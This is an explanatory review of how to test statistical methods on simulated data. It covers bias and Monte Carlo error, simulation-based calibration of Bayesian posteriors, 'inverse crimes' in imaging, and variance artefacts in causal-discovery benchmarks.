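For a single drop, the bias of 0.006 is 0.02 of the uncertainty and makes no difference. Averaging the values of g from many drops reduces the uncertainty but not the bias. With 100 drops, the uncertainty is 0.027 and the bias is 0.2 of that, so a 95% interval still contains the true value 94.5% of the time. With 10,000 drops, the uncertainty is 0.0027 and the bias is about twice that, so the interval contains the true value only 44% of the time. The experimenter can avoid the problem by averaging the 10,000 times first and converting the average to g once. The noise in the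 average time is 100 times smaller than in a single time, and the bias is proportional to the square of the noise, so the bias falls by a factor of 10,000.

Beutler, Seo and colleagues (2016) tested their analysis of the Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey (BOSS), which mapped about 1.2 million galaxies, for bias before trusting its results. Their paper, *The clustering of galaxies in the completed SDSS-III Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey*, estimates how fast cosmic structure grows and two factors that correct the assumed distances along and across the line of sight. For the test, they took part in a masked challenge with 84 simulated catalogues that imitated one of the survey's galaxy samples. The catalogues are nearly independent, so averaging their results reduces the random scatter by a factor of √84, and the test could reveal a bias about nine times smaller than the uncertainty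 of the real measurement.

The averages differed from the true values by 0.0049 for the growth measure and by 0.0029 and 0.0034 for the distance factors. The real survey's uncertainty on the growth measure was between 0.044 and 0.051, depending on the distance of the galaxies. Beutler and colleagues reported that all three offsets were no more than about 10% of the measurement uncertainty.

An offset of that size is also about one Monte Carlo standard error, so the 84 catalogues can't show whether the analysis is biased, though they do limit how large the bias might be. Adding two standard errors to the offset gives a bias of about 0.3 of the measurement uncertainty, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 94%. That was good enough for this survey, but a survey with a tenth of the uncertainty would need a stricter test.

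Beutler and colleagues also had about 2,000 catalogues from a faster simulator, enough to reveal biases roughly 45 times smaller than the measurement uncertainty. But the faster simulator only approximates how gravity moves matter, so part of any offset might have come from the simulator. They instead based their estimate of the bias on the 84 catalogues from the more faithful simulations.

### Estimates that shrink towards the middle

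So far θ has been the same in every run. Testers often vary it instead, to see whether the candidate can tell different true values apart. A common score for this is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(θ̂ − θ)² / Σ(θ − average θ)²

R² compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average true value. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as the constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

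R² depends heavily on the range of true values that the tester picks. Gravity at sea level ranges from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles. If the tester draws g evenly from that range, a single drop timed with the same stopwatch gives an R² of about −360. With the same formula and stopwatch, R² is 0.99 if the tester draws g evenly between its values on the Moon and on Jupiter, 1.6 and 24.8 m/s². R² is useful when the simulated range matches the range users will meet, and is otherwise easy to inflate by including extreme cases.

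Because gravity varies so little across the Earth, a useless candidate can also have a low RMSE. A candidate that returns 9.805 whatever the stopwatch reading has an RMSE of 0.014, about one-nineteenth of the formula's 0.27. Its average bias is also zero, because its estimates are too high at the equator and too low at the poles. But it can't be used to find out whether gravity is stronger in Oslo than in Singapore.

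Many methods pull uncertain estimates part of the way to the average. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an unbiased method measures each one with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Halving every estimate lowers the RMSE over all cases from 1 to 0.71, but raises it for extreme values. A true value of 2 now gets an estimate of 1 on average, and the RMSE for such cases rises to 1.12. The halved estimates have a higher RMSE for true values more than about 1.7 from the mean, which make up about 8% of cases. If those are the sickest patients or the strongest earthquakes, the unbiased method may be the better choice.

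The correlation between the estimates and the true values doesn't show the shrinkage, because halving all the estimates leaves it unchanged at 0.71. Siepe and colleagues found simulation studies that scored methods by this correlation, and they caution that it gives very limited insight without the bias and the variance. A plot of the estimates against the true values does show the shrinkage. The points should follow a line with a slope of 1, but the halved estimates follow a line with a slope of one half.

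Hopkins, Kagalwala and colleagues (2024), in *How Do We Know What We Know?*, found a related problem in advice that political scientists had published on analysing repeated observations of the same units, such as countries. A fixed effects analysis estimates a separate baseline for each country. A random effects analysis pulls the baselines towards a common average and assumes that they are unrelated to the variable under study. The original article had recommended random effects when there were few observations per country, even if this assumption was slightly false, because that method had the lower RMSE.

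Hopkins and colleagues reran the simulation with 2,000 data sets per condition, reproduced the RMSE result exactly, and also measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The 95% intervals from fixed effects had 95% coverage throughout. The coverage of random effects fell as soon as the baselines were related to the variable, and approached zero when the relation was strong. In small samples, however, fixed effects often failed to detect a real effect. They advise testers to start with RMSE, coverage and power, and to use bias, scatter and the accuracy of the stated standard errors to find out why a method did badly.

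### Biases that cancel

A bias in one part of the range can hide an opposite bias in another. The 2,000 fast catalogues for BOSS contain a clear case, in the estimates of the growth measure for three overlapping bands of distance:

| Distance band | Average estimate | True value | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.471 | 0.484 | −0.013 |
| Middle | 0.484 | 0.483 | +0.001 |
| Farthest | 0.488 | 0.478 | +0.010 |

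The three biases average only −0.001, but the errors in the nearest and farthest bands are real. With so many catalogues, the Monte Carlo standard error of each band's average is only about 0.001, too small for chance to explain them. Each error is about a quarter of the survey's uncertainty in its band, which would do little harm to either measurement on its own.

The biases matter more to someone comparing the bands, because the true value falls slightly with distance while the average estimate rises. Cosmologists measure growth at several distances partly to test theories of gravity, and a larger survey with the same biases could report a trend in the wrong direction. The tester should therefore report the bias separately for each region where users will apply the method.

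### How often researchers report the uncertainty

Most simulation studies don't state the Monte Carlo uncertainty of their scores. White cites a survey of three leading statistics journals in 2007, in which only 8 of 323 articles with simulation results reported it. Siepe and colleagues found no measure of uncertainty in 77% of the 100 psychology papers they reviewed, even though they counted a box plot as one. The comparable survey of *Statistics in Medicine* counted only Monte Carlo standard errors, and 93% of papers lacked them. *Improving Reporting Standards For Simulation Studies* (Williams, 2024) also describes limited reporting in 100 studies from ecology and evolution.

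The omission matters because the typical study is fairly small. The median psychology study in Siepe and colleagues' review used 900 runs per condition, which gives an estimated power near 50% a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. A reader who sees powers of 50% and 52% therefore can't tell whether one method is better, unless the researchers ran both on the same data and reported the uncertainty of the difference. Siepe and colleagues recommend that papers whose Monte Carlo standard errors are too small to list state the largest one across all conditions, which takes one sentence.

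Many researchers also report too few kinds of score. Hopkins and colleagues had assistants code the simulation studies that five political science journals published between 2006 and 2016. Of these studies, 86% reported bias, 45% reported RMSE or MSE, 37% reported coverage or the false alarm rate, and 20% reported power. Studies most often reported bias alone, so readers cannot judge the typical size of an error or whether the intervals contain the true value as often as claimed.

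*Reporting Practices, Open Science Practices, and Trustworthiness of Simulation Studies in Psychology* surveyed 221 authors about a simulation paper they had published in 2023 or 2024. Few had reported Monte Carlo standard errors, and the survey team thinks the likely reasons are limited awareness and weak norms. For half of the papers, the respondents admitted leaving out some of the conditions, methods or scores they had tried. Only 35% of the researchers contacted replied, and they were describing their own work, so the true share of papers with such omissions may well be higher.

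## Checking whether stated uncertainties are right

A posterior implies an interval for every percentage, and its 95% intervals may have the right coverage while its 50% intervals don't. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test the whole posterior at once.

### Why one known answer isn't enough

In the earlier shrinkage example, the true values came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measurement error also had a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the correct posterior for a reading y is a bell curve centred at half the reading, y/2, with a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71.

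Talts and colleagues use this model to show how a single test can mislead. Suppose the true value is 0 and the reading happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has its centre at 1.05, and its 80% interval, from 0.14 to 1.96, misses the true value. Now suppose a programmer enters both variances as 10 instead of 1. The centre stays at 1.05, but the standard deviation grows to 2.24, and the 80% interval now runs from −1.8 to 3.9 and contains 0. The faulty program passes and the correct one fails. (The paper gives the correct standard deviation as 0.5, which is actually the variance, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

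Repeating the test with the same true value doesn't solve the problem because, as *Bayesian Workflow* points out, Bayesian intervals are calibrated only on average over the prior. In this example, the correct 95% interval contains the true value 99.4% of the time if that value is 0, 78% of the time if it is 2, and 41% of the time if it is 3. The average is 95% because values near 0 are much more common. A tester who always used 2 would reject a correct program. Each repetition therefore has to use a new true value drawn from the prior.

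### Ranking the true value

Most Bayesian software returns a posterior as a list of *draws*, which are random values taken from it. Simulation-based calibration compares these draws with the true value:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set using that value.
3. Run the method under test on the data and collect L draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the *rank*, a whole number from 0 to L.
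5. Repeat the process many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the method computes the posterior correctly, all L + 1 ranks are equally common and the histogram is flat, apart from random variation.

Suppose that in one run the true value is 0.8 and the measurement error is 0.7, so the reading is 1.5. The correct posterior is centred at 0.75. If three draws from it are 0.21, 0.60 and 1.32, two are smaller than the true value, so the rank is 2. Three draws allow four possible ranks, each of which should occur in 25% of runs. In a model with several parameters, the tester usually ranks each one separately.

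### Why the ranks are uniform

The derivation starts from two ways of writing the probability of a true value θ together with a data set y:

p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

The left side describes the simulator drawing a true value from the prior and then producing data from it. The right side describes the opposite order, drawing a data set from everything the simulator can produce and then a true value from the posterior for that data set. Both orders produce each pair of true value and data set equally often, so for any given data set, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior.

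If the method under test is correct, its L draws come from that posterior too. The true value and these draws are then L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, describes this as a guessing game: if someone mixes the true value in with the posterior draws, no strategy can pick it out more often than chance. The true value therefore has a probability of 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank in the order.

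Talts and colleagues prove the same result by calculus. Let u be the share of the posterior that lies below the true value. Because the true value is a draw from the posterior, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the L draws has a probability u of being smaller than the true value, so for a given u the rank follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over u gives

P(rank = r) = L!/(r!(L − r)!) × ∫₀¹ uʳ(1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ du = L!/(r!(L − r)!) × r!(L − r)!/(L + 1)! = 1/(L + 1)

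The result doesn't depend on the form of the prior or the model. Coverage can also be calculated from the ranks. With 99 draws there are 100 possible ranks, and the interval from the fifth-smallest draw to the fifth-largest contains the true value whenever the rank is between 5 and 94. Those are 90 of the 100 ranks, so the interval has 90% coverage if the histogram is flat. The same reasoning applies to intervals of other widths.

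### Reading the histogram

The shape of an uneven histogram shows what is wrong with the posterior. For three draws and a bell-shaped posterior, the ranks come up this often:

| Posterior that the method returns | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the correct width | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Twice the correct width | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
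| One standard deviation too high | 55% | 25% | 13% | 7% |

When the posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies outside all of its draws, so the lowest and highest ranks are the most common and the histogram is U-shaped. When the posterior is too wide, draws usually fall on both sides of the true value, so the histogram has a hump in the middle. When the posterior is too high, most draws exceed the true value, so low ranks are the most common and the histogram slopes down from left to right. When the posterior is too low, the histogram slopes up.

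Correlated draws can make a correct posterior look wrong. Many programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates each draw by moving from the previous one. Neighbouring draws therefore tend to be similar and to fall on the same side of the true value, so too many ranks land at the extremes. Talts and colleagues remove this effect by *thinning*, keeping only draws far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent.

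Even a correct method gives a slightly uneven histogram because the number of runs is finite. Talts and colleagues shade the range that would contain 99% of this random variation and suggest about 20 runs per bar. A much smaller test can rule out only large errors. Modrák (2022), in *Simulation based calibration checking workflow*, ran a model ten times and discarded two runs because of warnings from the algorithm. Nothing looked obviously wrong in the other eight, but the true coverage of one parameter's 90% interval could still have been anywhere from 40% to 93%.

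A histogram can miss small errors even in a large test. Talts and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a method called INLA, which replaces slow posterior calculations with a fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Every bar of the rank histogram was within the expected range, but a cumulative plot, which adds up the bars from left to right, showed slightly too many low ranks. The approximation is less accurate when a survey finds very few infections. They judged it good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for Australia, where it was 0.1%.

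### Finding the cause of a failure

The check uses a simulator, a program that specifies the model to be fitted, and an algorithm that computes the posterior. A failure shows that these three don't match, but not which one is wrong. Talts and colleagues simulated regression slopes from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitted them with a program that set the standard deviation to 1. The histogram was U-shaped even though the algorithm worked properly.

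The check is especially useful when a model is easy to simulate but hard to fit. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) used a problem from a user forum, which was to estimate four proportions that add up to 1 and must be in increasing order. Simulating such proportions only takes sorting, but the fitting program needs a correction factor that is awkward to derive. They tried three derivations, one of which had an exponent off by one, and the check exposed the error within a few hundred simulations. The error biased the estimates only slightly, and they think an informal inspection would probably have missed it.

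Sometimes the algorithm gives a warning that it has failed on a data set. Modrák explains that a tester may discard such runs if the decision depends only on the simulated data and not on the hidden true value. The derivation still holds, but the check applies only to the kinds of data that remain.

### A method that ignores the data

A method can pass the check without using the data. Suppose a program ignores the reading and always returns draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so the L + 1 values again come from a single distribution, and every rank is equally likely. The program's 95% intervals also have 95% coverage, but they are as wide as they would be without a measurement.

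The histogram is flat because two errors cancel. In the shrinkage example, when the reading is positive, the true value is usually above average, so it tends to exceed draws from the prior. With three draws, the ranks 0 to 3 come up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. For negative readings, the percentages are reversed. Positive and negative readings are equally common, so each rank comes up 25% of the time overall. Modrák and colleagues found the same pattern when they split their simulations by the average of the data.

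Modrák and colleagues showed that this blind spot, which several earlier papers had treated as a built-in limit of the method, comes from ranking only the parameters. The tester can avoid it by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, which they call a *test quantity*. They most recommend the likelihood, which is the probability (or, for continuous data, the probability density) that the model gives to the simulated data for a particular parameter value. The tester calculates it for the true value and for each posterior draw, then counts how many draws have a lower likelihood than the true value.

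In the shrinkage example, values closer to the reading have a higher likelihood. If the posterior is correct, the true value is closer to the reading than a posterior draw is 50% of the time. If the program returns the prior instead, the true value is closer about 70% of the time, because the reading depends on the true value but not on the draw. The ranks then cluster at the high end.

Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown averages and three data points. A program that returned the prior passed every test based on the parameters alone, but a test based on the likelihood detected the error after a handful of simulations. Detecting the error in a program that ignored only the first data point took about 20 simulations. When the data set had 20 points, ignoring one barely changed the posterior, and the likelihood of the whole data set showed only a small discrepancy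 after 1,000 simulations. Testing the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error much sooner, so testers who suspect a fault in how a program reads its data should also rank the likelihood of parts of the data.

The likelihood also helps detect errors in the relationships between parameters. If a program gets each average right but the correlation between them wrong, ranking the averages separately gives two flat histograms, which reveal no error. The likelihood depends on both averages, and it was the first quantity to show serious problems in this case.

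Modrák and colleagues also prove that every wrong posterior fails the check for some data-dependent quantity. Their proof uses the ratio of the correct posterior to the computed one, which a tester can't calculate without knowing the correct posterior. In practice, they recommend ranking the parameters, the likelihood and a few quantities that matter to the user. Adding many more raises the chance that one will fail by luck.

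### Checking the region the data point to

The original check averages over the whole prior, but a scientist with a finished experiment wants to know whether the method works on that experiment's data. Many analysts deliberately choose a wide prior, so the data may be consistent with only a small part of it. If the method fails only there, the failures may be too rare to affect the histogram. Errors in opposite directions in different regions can also cancel.

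Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the check on parameter values that are plausible given the observed data. They fit the model to the observed data and draw parameter values from the posterior. For each value, they simulate a new data set, refit the model to the observed and simulated data together, and rank the value among the new posterior draws.

The earlier derivation still applies because, under Bayes' rule, the posterior from one data set serves as the prior for the next. The parameter value is now a draw from this updated prior, so its rank should again be uniform.

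Säilynoja and colleagues argue that the check can detect errors even though the method under test also produces the posterior that starts the process. An error in either fit would make the ranks uneven, and a biased method is very unlikely to give consistent answers after receiving more data. One exception is a method that returns the original prior both times, since its two answers would agree perfectly. Ranking the likelihood would expose it here as well, and they do this in their first two case studies.

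The first of these is a model of 50 groups with five observations each. Programmers can write it in two mathematically equivalent ways. A "centred" program estimates each group's average directly, while a "non-centred" one estimates how far each group is from the overall average, in units of the spread between groups. In 500 runs of the original check, both programs passed. Säilynoja and colleagues then checked them on two particular data sets:

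| Data set | Centred program | Non-centred program |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ a lot, little noise | Passed | Failed on the overall average and the spread between groups |
| Groups nearly identical, much noise | Failed, often overestimating the spread | Passed, with a hint of overestimation |

The choice of program therefore depends on the data. The software also warned about the bad fits, but its warnings don't give the direction or size of the error.

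In the second case study, by contrast, the original check suggested poor calibration, but the new one found no problem near the observed data. The data were the numbers of hare and lynx pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company collected between 1900 and 1920, and the model was a pair of equations for how predators and prey affect each other's numbers. The wide priors allowed parameter combinations that produced unrealistic populations, which were also slow to fit. The original check took 6.5 hours for 250 runs, while the new one took 2.5 hours for 500. An analyst relying on the original check might have spent days repairing a method that already worked for the pelt data.

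The third case study used neural networks trained to return posteriors for two models that link brain recordings to how a person gathers evidence before making a choice. Both networks passed the original check. The first network had minor problems on one of two real data sets and none on the other. On both data sets, the second gave badly wrong posteriors for the average time the brain takes to encode what the person sees. The networks had trained only on simulated data, and good average performance there didn't guarantee accurate posteriors for these two experiments.

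Passing the new check is, in the paper's words, "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for trusting the posterior. The check could still miss a small problem region or opposite errors that cancel, though it is less likely to miss either. The second fit also uses twice as much data as the first, so its posterior may be narrower and easier or harder to compute. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using random subsets of the combined data if this is a concern.

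### Neural networks that return posteriors

These checks suit neural networks because a trained network returns a posterior almost instantly, while Markov chain Monte Carlo needs a new and often slow fit for each run of the check. The checks also matter more for networks, which lack the built-in warnings of the older algorithms.

Deistler and colleagues trained a network to estimate the masses of two merging black holes from simulated gravitational waves, using 75,000 simulations that each contained two recordings of 8,192 measurements. The network passed three checks. The first used the ranks of each parameter. The second, expected coverage, tests whether regions of the joint posterior for both masses contain the true pair as often as they should. The third, TARP, picks a random point in the space of possible masses and counts how many posterior draws are closer to it than the true pair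 is. This count should be uniformly distributed for the same reason that ranks are.

Joint checks can detect a wrong correlation between parameters that ranking each parameter separately misses, but they don't show which parameter is at fault. The two kinds of check can also give conflicting results. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) tested networks on samples five times larger than any they had trained on. The two networks with the most uniform ranks had joint coverage that was too low, while another had better joint coverage but less uniform ranks. The paper concludes that "no single diagnostic therefore establishes posterior calibration".

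The blind spot is a practical danger with networks, since one that has learned nothing from its training data may simply return the prior. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software library with four such checks built in, warns that an uninformative posterior can pass the ranking test. Ranking the likelihood would catch this, but people often use these networks because nobody can calculate the likelihood. A tester can instead rank another quantity that combines the parameter with the data. In the shrinkage example, reversing the sign of the true value and the draws whenever the reading is negative is enough. The two errors then add up instead of cancelling, and a program that returns the prior gives ranks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

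The way a network trains can also rule out the standard checks. *Sequential* methods save computing time by running most of their simulations near the parameter values that fit one particular observation. Their training values no longer come from the original prior, so the usual ranking test doesn't apply directly. Thiele recommends that cosmologists generally avoid sequential methods so that they can still check the network.

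### The limits of a pass

A pass shows that the method draws the right conclusions from data its own simulator produced, at least for the quantities the tester ranked. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the user guide for the Stan statistical programming language, gives an example in which the simulator draws data from a distribution with more extreme values than a bell curve, while the fitted model assumes a bell curve. The ranks for the average look uniform, but those for the spread are clearly uneven. The check detects this mismatch because the simulator and the fitted model differ. If both had assumed a bell curve and only the real data had the extra extreme values, every histogram would have been flat and the check would have missed the problem.

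Checking near the observed data has the same limit. Säilynoja and colleagues use the real data to choose which parameter values to simulate from, but they point out that the ranks should be uniform even if the model is wrong about the process that produced those data.

The falling ball shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a program estimates g from 100 timed drops, and both the program and its simulator leave out air resistance. On simulated drops, the ranks are uniform and the 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Now suppose air adds 0.02 seconds to each real fall, a plausible delay for a sports ball. The program would estimate g at about 9.54 m/s², ten standard errors below the true value of 9.81, with a 95% interval from 9.49 to 9.59.

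## When the simulator and the model share assumptions

The program that left out air resistance passed its checks because its simulator left out air resistance too. A simulator and a candidate can also share a numerical error. The stepping program described earlier, which uses steps of 0.1 seconds, lands the ball about 0.05 seconds late. Suppose the candidate estimates g by running this same program with many values of g and picking the one that lands the ball at the observed time, instead of using g = 2h/t². It returns exactly 9.81 when given the simulated time, so the test shows no error, but it returns about 10.5 when given the exact time.

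Researchers in imaging and geophysics work on inverse problems, in which they infer a hidden object from its effects, such as the inside of a body from X-rays or layers of rock from seismic echoes. To solve such a problem on a computer, they discretise it, replacing the continuous object with a grid of numbers. They call it an *inverse crime* to generate test data with the same discretised equations that they then use to recover the object.

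### Four cells and four beams

A scan of an object divided into four cells shows why the recovery comes out nearly perfect. Each cell has a single density:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

The scanner adds up the densities along four beams. The top row gives 1 + 3 = 4, the bottom row 6, the left column 3, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right 5. The reconstruction program solves these four equations for the four unknown densities. It finds the top-left cell from (left column + diagonal − bottom row)/2 = (3 + 5 − 6)/2 = 1, then subtracts to get the top right (4 − 1 = 3), bottom left (3 − 1 = 2) and bottom right (5 − 1 = 4). The recovered densities are exact because the simulator added up the same cells that the program assumes each beam crosses. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each beam makes them wrong by only about 0.04 to 0.07.

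A real object has detail inside each cell. Suppose the bottom-right cell consists of four smaller squares, with densities 5 and 3 in its upper half and 3 and 5 in its lower half, so that its average is still 4. The row and column beams are as wide as a cell and measure 4, 6 and 3 as before. The diagonal beam is thin and crosses only the two squares of density 5 in that cell, so it measures 1 + 5 = 6. The program then recovers densities of 1.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Every cell is wrong by 0.5, roughly ten times the effect of the noise, and the matched test did not reveal this error.

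*Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a chapter of online course notes, writes the measured data y as

y = Kx + (K_sim x_sim − Kx) + e

where K is the program's grid model, x is the object on that grid, K_sim and x_sim are the finer model and object, and e is noise. The bracket is the model error. In the example it is 1 for the diagonal beam and 0 for the others. A tester who makes the data with K sets the bracket to zero for every beam, and so removes the discrepancy that Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation includes as δ.

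### Wirgin's objection

The term "inverse crime" comes from Colton and Kress's 1992 textbook on wave scattering. They warned that matched data lead to "trivial inversion" and wanted testers to simulate the data with a program that had "no connection to the inverse solver".

In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin disputed that the recovery is always trivial. The true value normally fits the data in a matched test, but other values may fit too. In one of Wirgin's examples, a wave hits a flat mirror head-on and the researcher infers the mirror's position from the reflection. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength lengthens the round trip by a whole wavelength and leaves the reflection unchanged. With a wavelength of 1 m, a mirror at 0.3 m therefore gives the same data as one at 0.8, 1.3 or 1.8 m. With a second wavelength of 0.8 m, the matching positions are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 m, so within the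 first 2 m only 0.3 m fits both measurements. The researcher can thus learn from the matched test, before building the instrument, that one frequency isn't enough.

Wirgin also examined what happens when the two models differ. Suppose the simulator computes p + 0.2p² from a hidden value p, and the recovery program assumes that the data equal p. For p = 0.5 the data are 0.55, so the program's answer is 10% too high. The error grows with the size of the omitted term, and Wirgin concluded that anyone who wants an accurate recovery should ignore the advice to keep the models unconnected. That makes sense for a researcher fitting real data, who should use the model closest to nature. A tester, however, wants to know how large such errors could be. Wirgin's argument is stronger against an arbitrary mismatch, because the error it produces doesn't indicate the error on real data.

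### Finer grids, different solvers and real noise

The usual remedy is to simulate the data on a finer grid than the reconstruction uses. *VASTO* (2026), which recovers the shape of blood vessels and the flow inside them from a series of scans, was tested this way. When the researchers ran the true vessel shape through the coarser reconstruction model, the result differed from the simulated data by 1.2%, so even the correct shape could not fit the data perfectly. The simulation and the reconstruction still applied the same smoothing filter to the vessel shape.

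Testers can also use different numerical methods for the simulation and the reconstruction. *Stochastic Reconstruction of the Speed of Sound in Breast Ultrasound Computed Tomography* (2025) simulates the sound wave moment by moment on pixels of 0.2 mm, then reconstructs the tissue frequency by frequency on pixels of at least 0.32 mm. The paper describes this as a test without an inverse crime, but both programs treat sound as moving in two dimensions, while in a real breast it also scatters out of the plane. Changing the solver exposes numerical errors but not errors in the physics that both programs share.

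A third variation is to test a method on cruder data than it learned from. *AdjointFlow* (2026) tests a learned solver, trained on waves simulated with an eighth-order scheme, on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. A scheme's order sets how quickly its numerical error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

An inverse crime makes a method look better than it is, by an amount that depends on the noise. Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, reconstructed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from simulated X-ray measurements at 20 angles. One method, total variation, finds an image that fits the data without too much change between neighbouring pixels. The other alternates between fitting the data and cleaning the image with a neural network trained on digits. Abo Oraig simulated the measurements once with the same equations used for reconstruction, which is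 the inverse crime, and once on a grid five times finer.

Without noise, simulating the data on a finer grid lowered total variation's score from 36.0 to 33.2 decibels, almost doubling its mean squared error. The network method's score rose by 0.3 decibels, so total variation's lead shrank by about half. With a little noise, the choice of grid could even change which method scored higher. The network method was 0.75 decibels behind a version of total variation that keeps pixel values within their permitted range on matched data, but 0.35 ahead on the finer-grid data. At the higher noise levels, the choice of grid changed the gap between the network method and ordinary total variation by at most 0.16 decibels, because the model error was then no more than about 7% of the noise.

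The course notes contain an accidental example of the same effect. A short program recovers a smooth signal from 40 noisy readings, first with a matched model and then with a slight blur that the model leaves out. The program prints a message that the second test is less favourable, but the error was 0.0191 without the blur and 0.0189 with it. The blur changed the signal by less than the noise did. A tester can check for this in advance by comparing the size of the mismatch with that of the noise.

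Some testers add no noise to the simulated data and only tell the recovery program how large the noise is supposed to be. *Adding Noise to Synthetic Data*, a page for geophysicists, shows that this can make a method look worse than it is. Its example uses Occam's inversion, which looks for the simplest model that fits the data to within their error bars. The true model is a line with a slope of 1, the error bars are 0.75, and "simplest" means flattest. Given data without noise, the method recovered a slope of 0.74, because it flattened the line until it missed the points by 0.75 on average. (For points spread evenly from 0 to 10, a slope that is 0.26 too low produces that misfit.) With noise added, the noise accounted for part of the allowed misfit, so the method flattened the line less and recovered a slope of 0.89.

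### Matched data as a check of code

Matched data are still the right choice for finding programming errors. If the four-cell program returned anything other than 1, 3, 2 and 4 from noise-free matched data, the programmer would know that the code was wrong, because the physics, the grid and the measurements all agree by construction. With mismatched data, the programmer couldn't tell a bug from a model error. Simulation-based calibration also depends on this agreement.

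Running both tests also measures how much error the mismatch adds. In the four-cell scan, the error rises from 0 on matched data to 0.5 on the finer object. The code is the same in both tests, so the whole increase comes from the detail that the grid leaves out.

### Sorting variables by variance

A simulator can favour a method without anyone copying its equations. The Beyond-2pt organisers, for example, kept the hidden parameters inside the range on which the teams' emulators had trained. Another well-documented case comes from *causal discovery*, where algorithms infer from a table of measurements which variables cause which. They usually output a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows from causes to effects that never forms a loop. Few real systems have a known graph, so researchers mostly test these algorithms on simulated ones. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random strength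 and each variable some noise, and generate data.

Suppose X and an independent noise term are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, and Y = 1.5X plus the noise, which gives Y a variance of 3.25. Exactly the same distribution would result if Y caused X, through X = 0.46Y plus noise with a variance of 0.31. The data alone therefore can't show which variable is the cause. But someone who knows how such simulations work can guess that it is the variable with the smaller variance, and will usually be correct. This guess involves no causal reasoning, and it depends on the units. If X is a length in metres and someone records it in feet, its variance becomes 10.8 and the same rule gives Y as the cause.

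Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found this pattern throughout the standard benchmarks. They defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths in a graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting half. At 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0.5 it is no better than chance. Benchmarks typically drew arrow strengths between 0.5 and 2, positive or negative. Two-thirds of these are larger than 1 in size, which is enough to give the effect a larger variance than its cause unless other influences cancel part of it. The variance also builds up along a chain. For example, if Y has a variance of 3.25 and Z = 1.5Y plus unit noise, Z has a variance of 8.3. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the paper's linear simulations.

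Reisach and colleagues then built a simple baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on those before it, dropping unneeded predictors. On the raw simulated data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms with strong published results. When the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, sortnregress did no better than the same regression with the variables in random order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise also did far worse than before, although the causal graphs hadn't changed.

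The two-variable example shows why. NOTEARS searches for the graph with the smallest total squared error. For an arrow from X to Y, the total is the variance of X plus the noise in Y, or 1 + 1 = 2. For the reverse arrow it is 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so the algorithm picks the correct direction. After rescaling, both totals are 1.31, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two directions. With X in feet, the totals are 11.8 and 6.6, and it picks the wrong direction.

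On a real data set of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and neither group of algorithms did consistently better than the other. High scores on the simulated benchmarks therefore gave little reason to expect high scores on data like these.

### Clues that survive rescaling

Rescaling the data removes the clue in the variances but leaves others. In the chain from X to Y to Z, the correlation is 0.83 between X and Y and 0.94 between Y and Z, and changing the units does not affect either. Correlations tend to rise along simulated chains like this one, and Reisach and colleagues used that tendency to guess the direction of such chains more often than chance. A 2023 follow-up described a related clue, that variables later in the causal order are often easier to predict from all the others.

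Other researchers responded with new ways of generating data. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, tested four schemes, all of which kept varsortability near 0.5. They found that the shape of the graphs also gives clues to the causal order. Suppose A and B both cause C and have no other connection. Then A and B are each correlated only with C, while C is correlated with both. An algorithm that orders variables by how many others they are correlated with will put C last, whatever the units.

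They proved that, apart from coincidental cancellations, this count never falls along an arrow. In the random graphs that most researchers use, with one to five arrows per variable, it usually rises. On the sparsest of these graphs, under some of the schemes, an algorithm that sorts by the count came close to the best method they tested. In graphs from real applications, the agreement between the count and the causal order ranged from chance level to 0.96, so simulated benchmarks mainly cover the easy end of that range.

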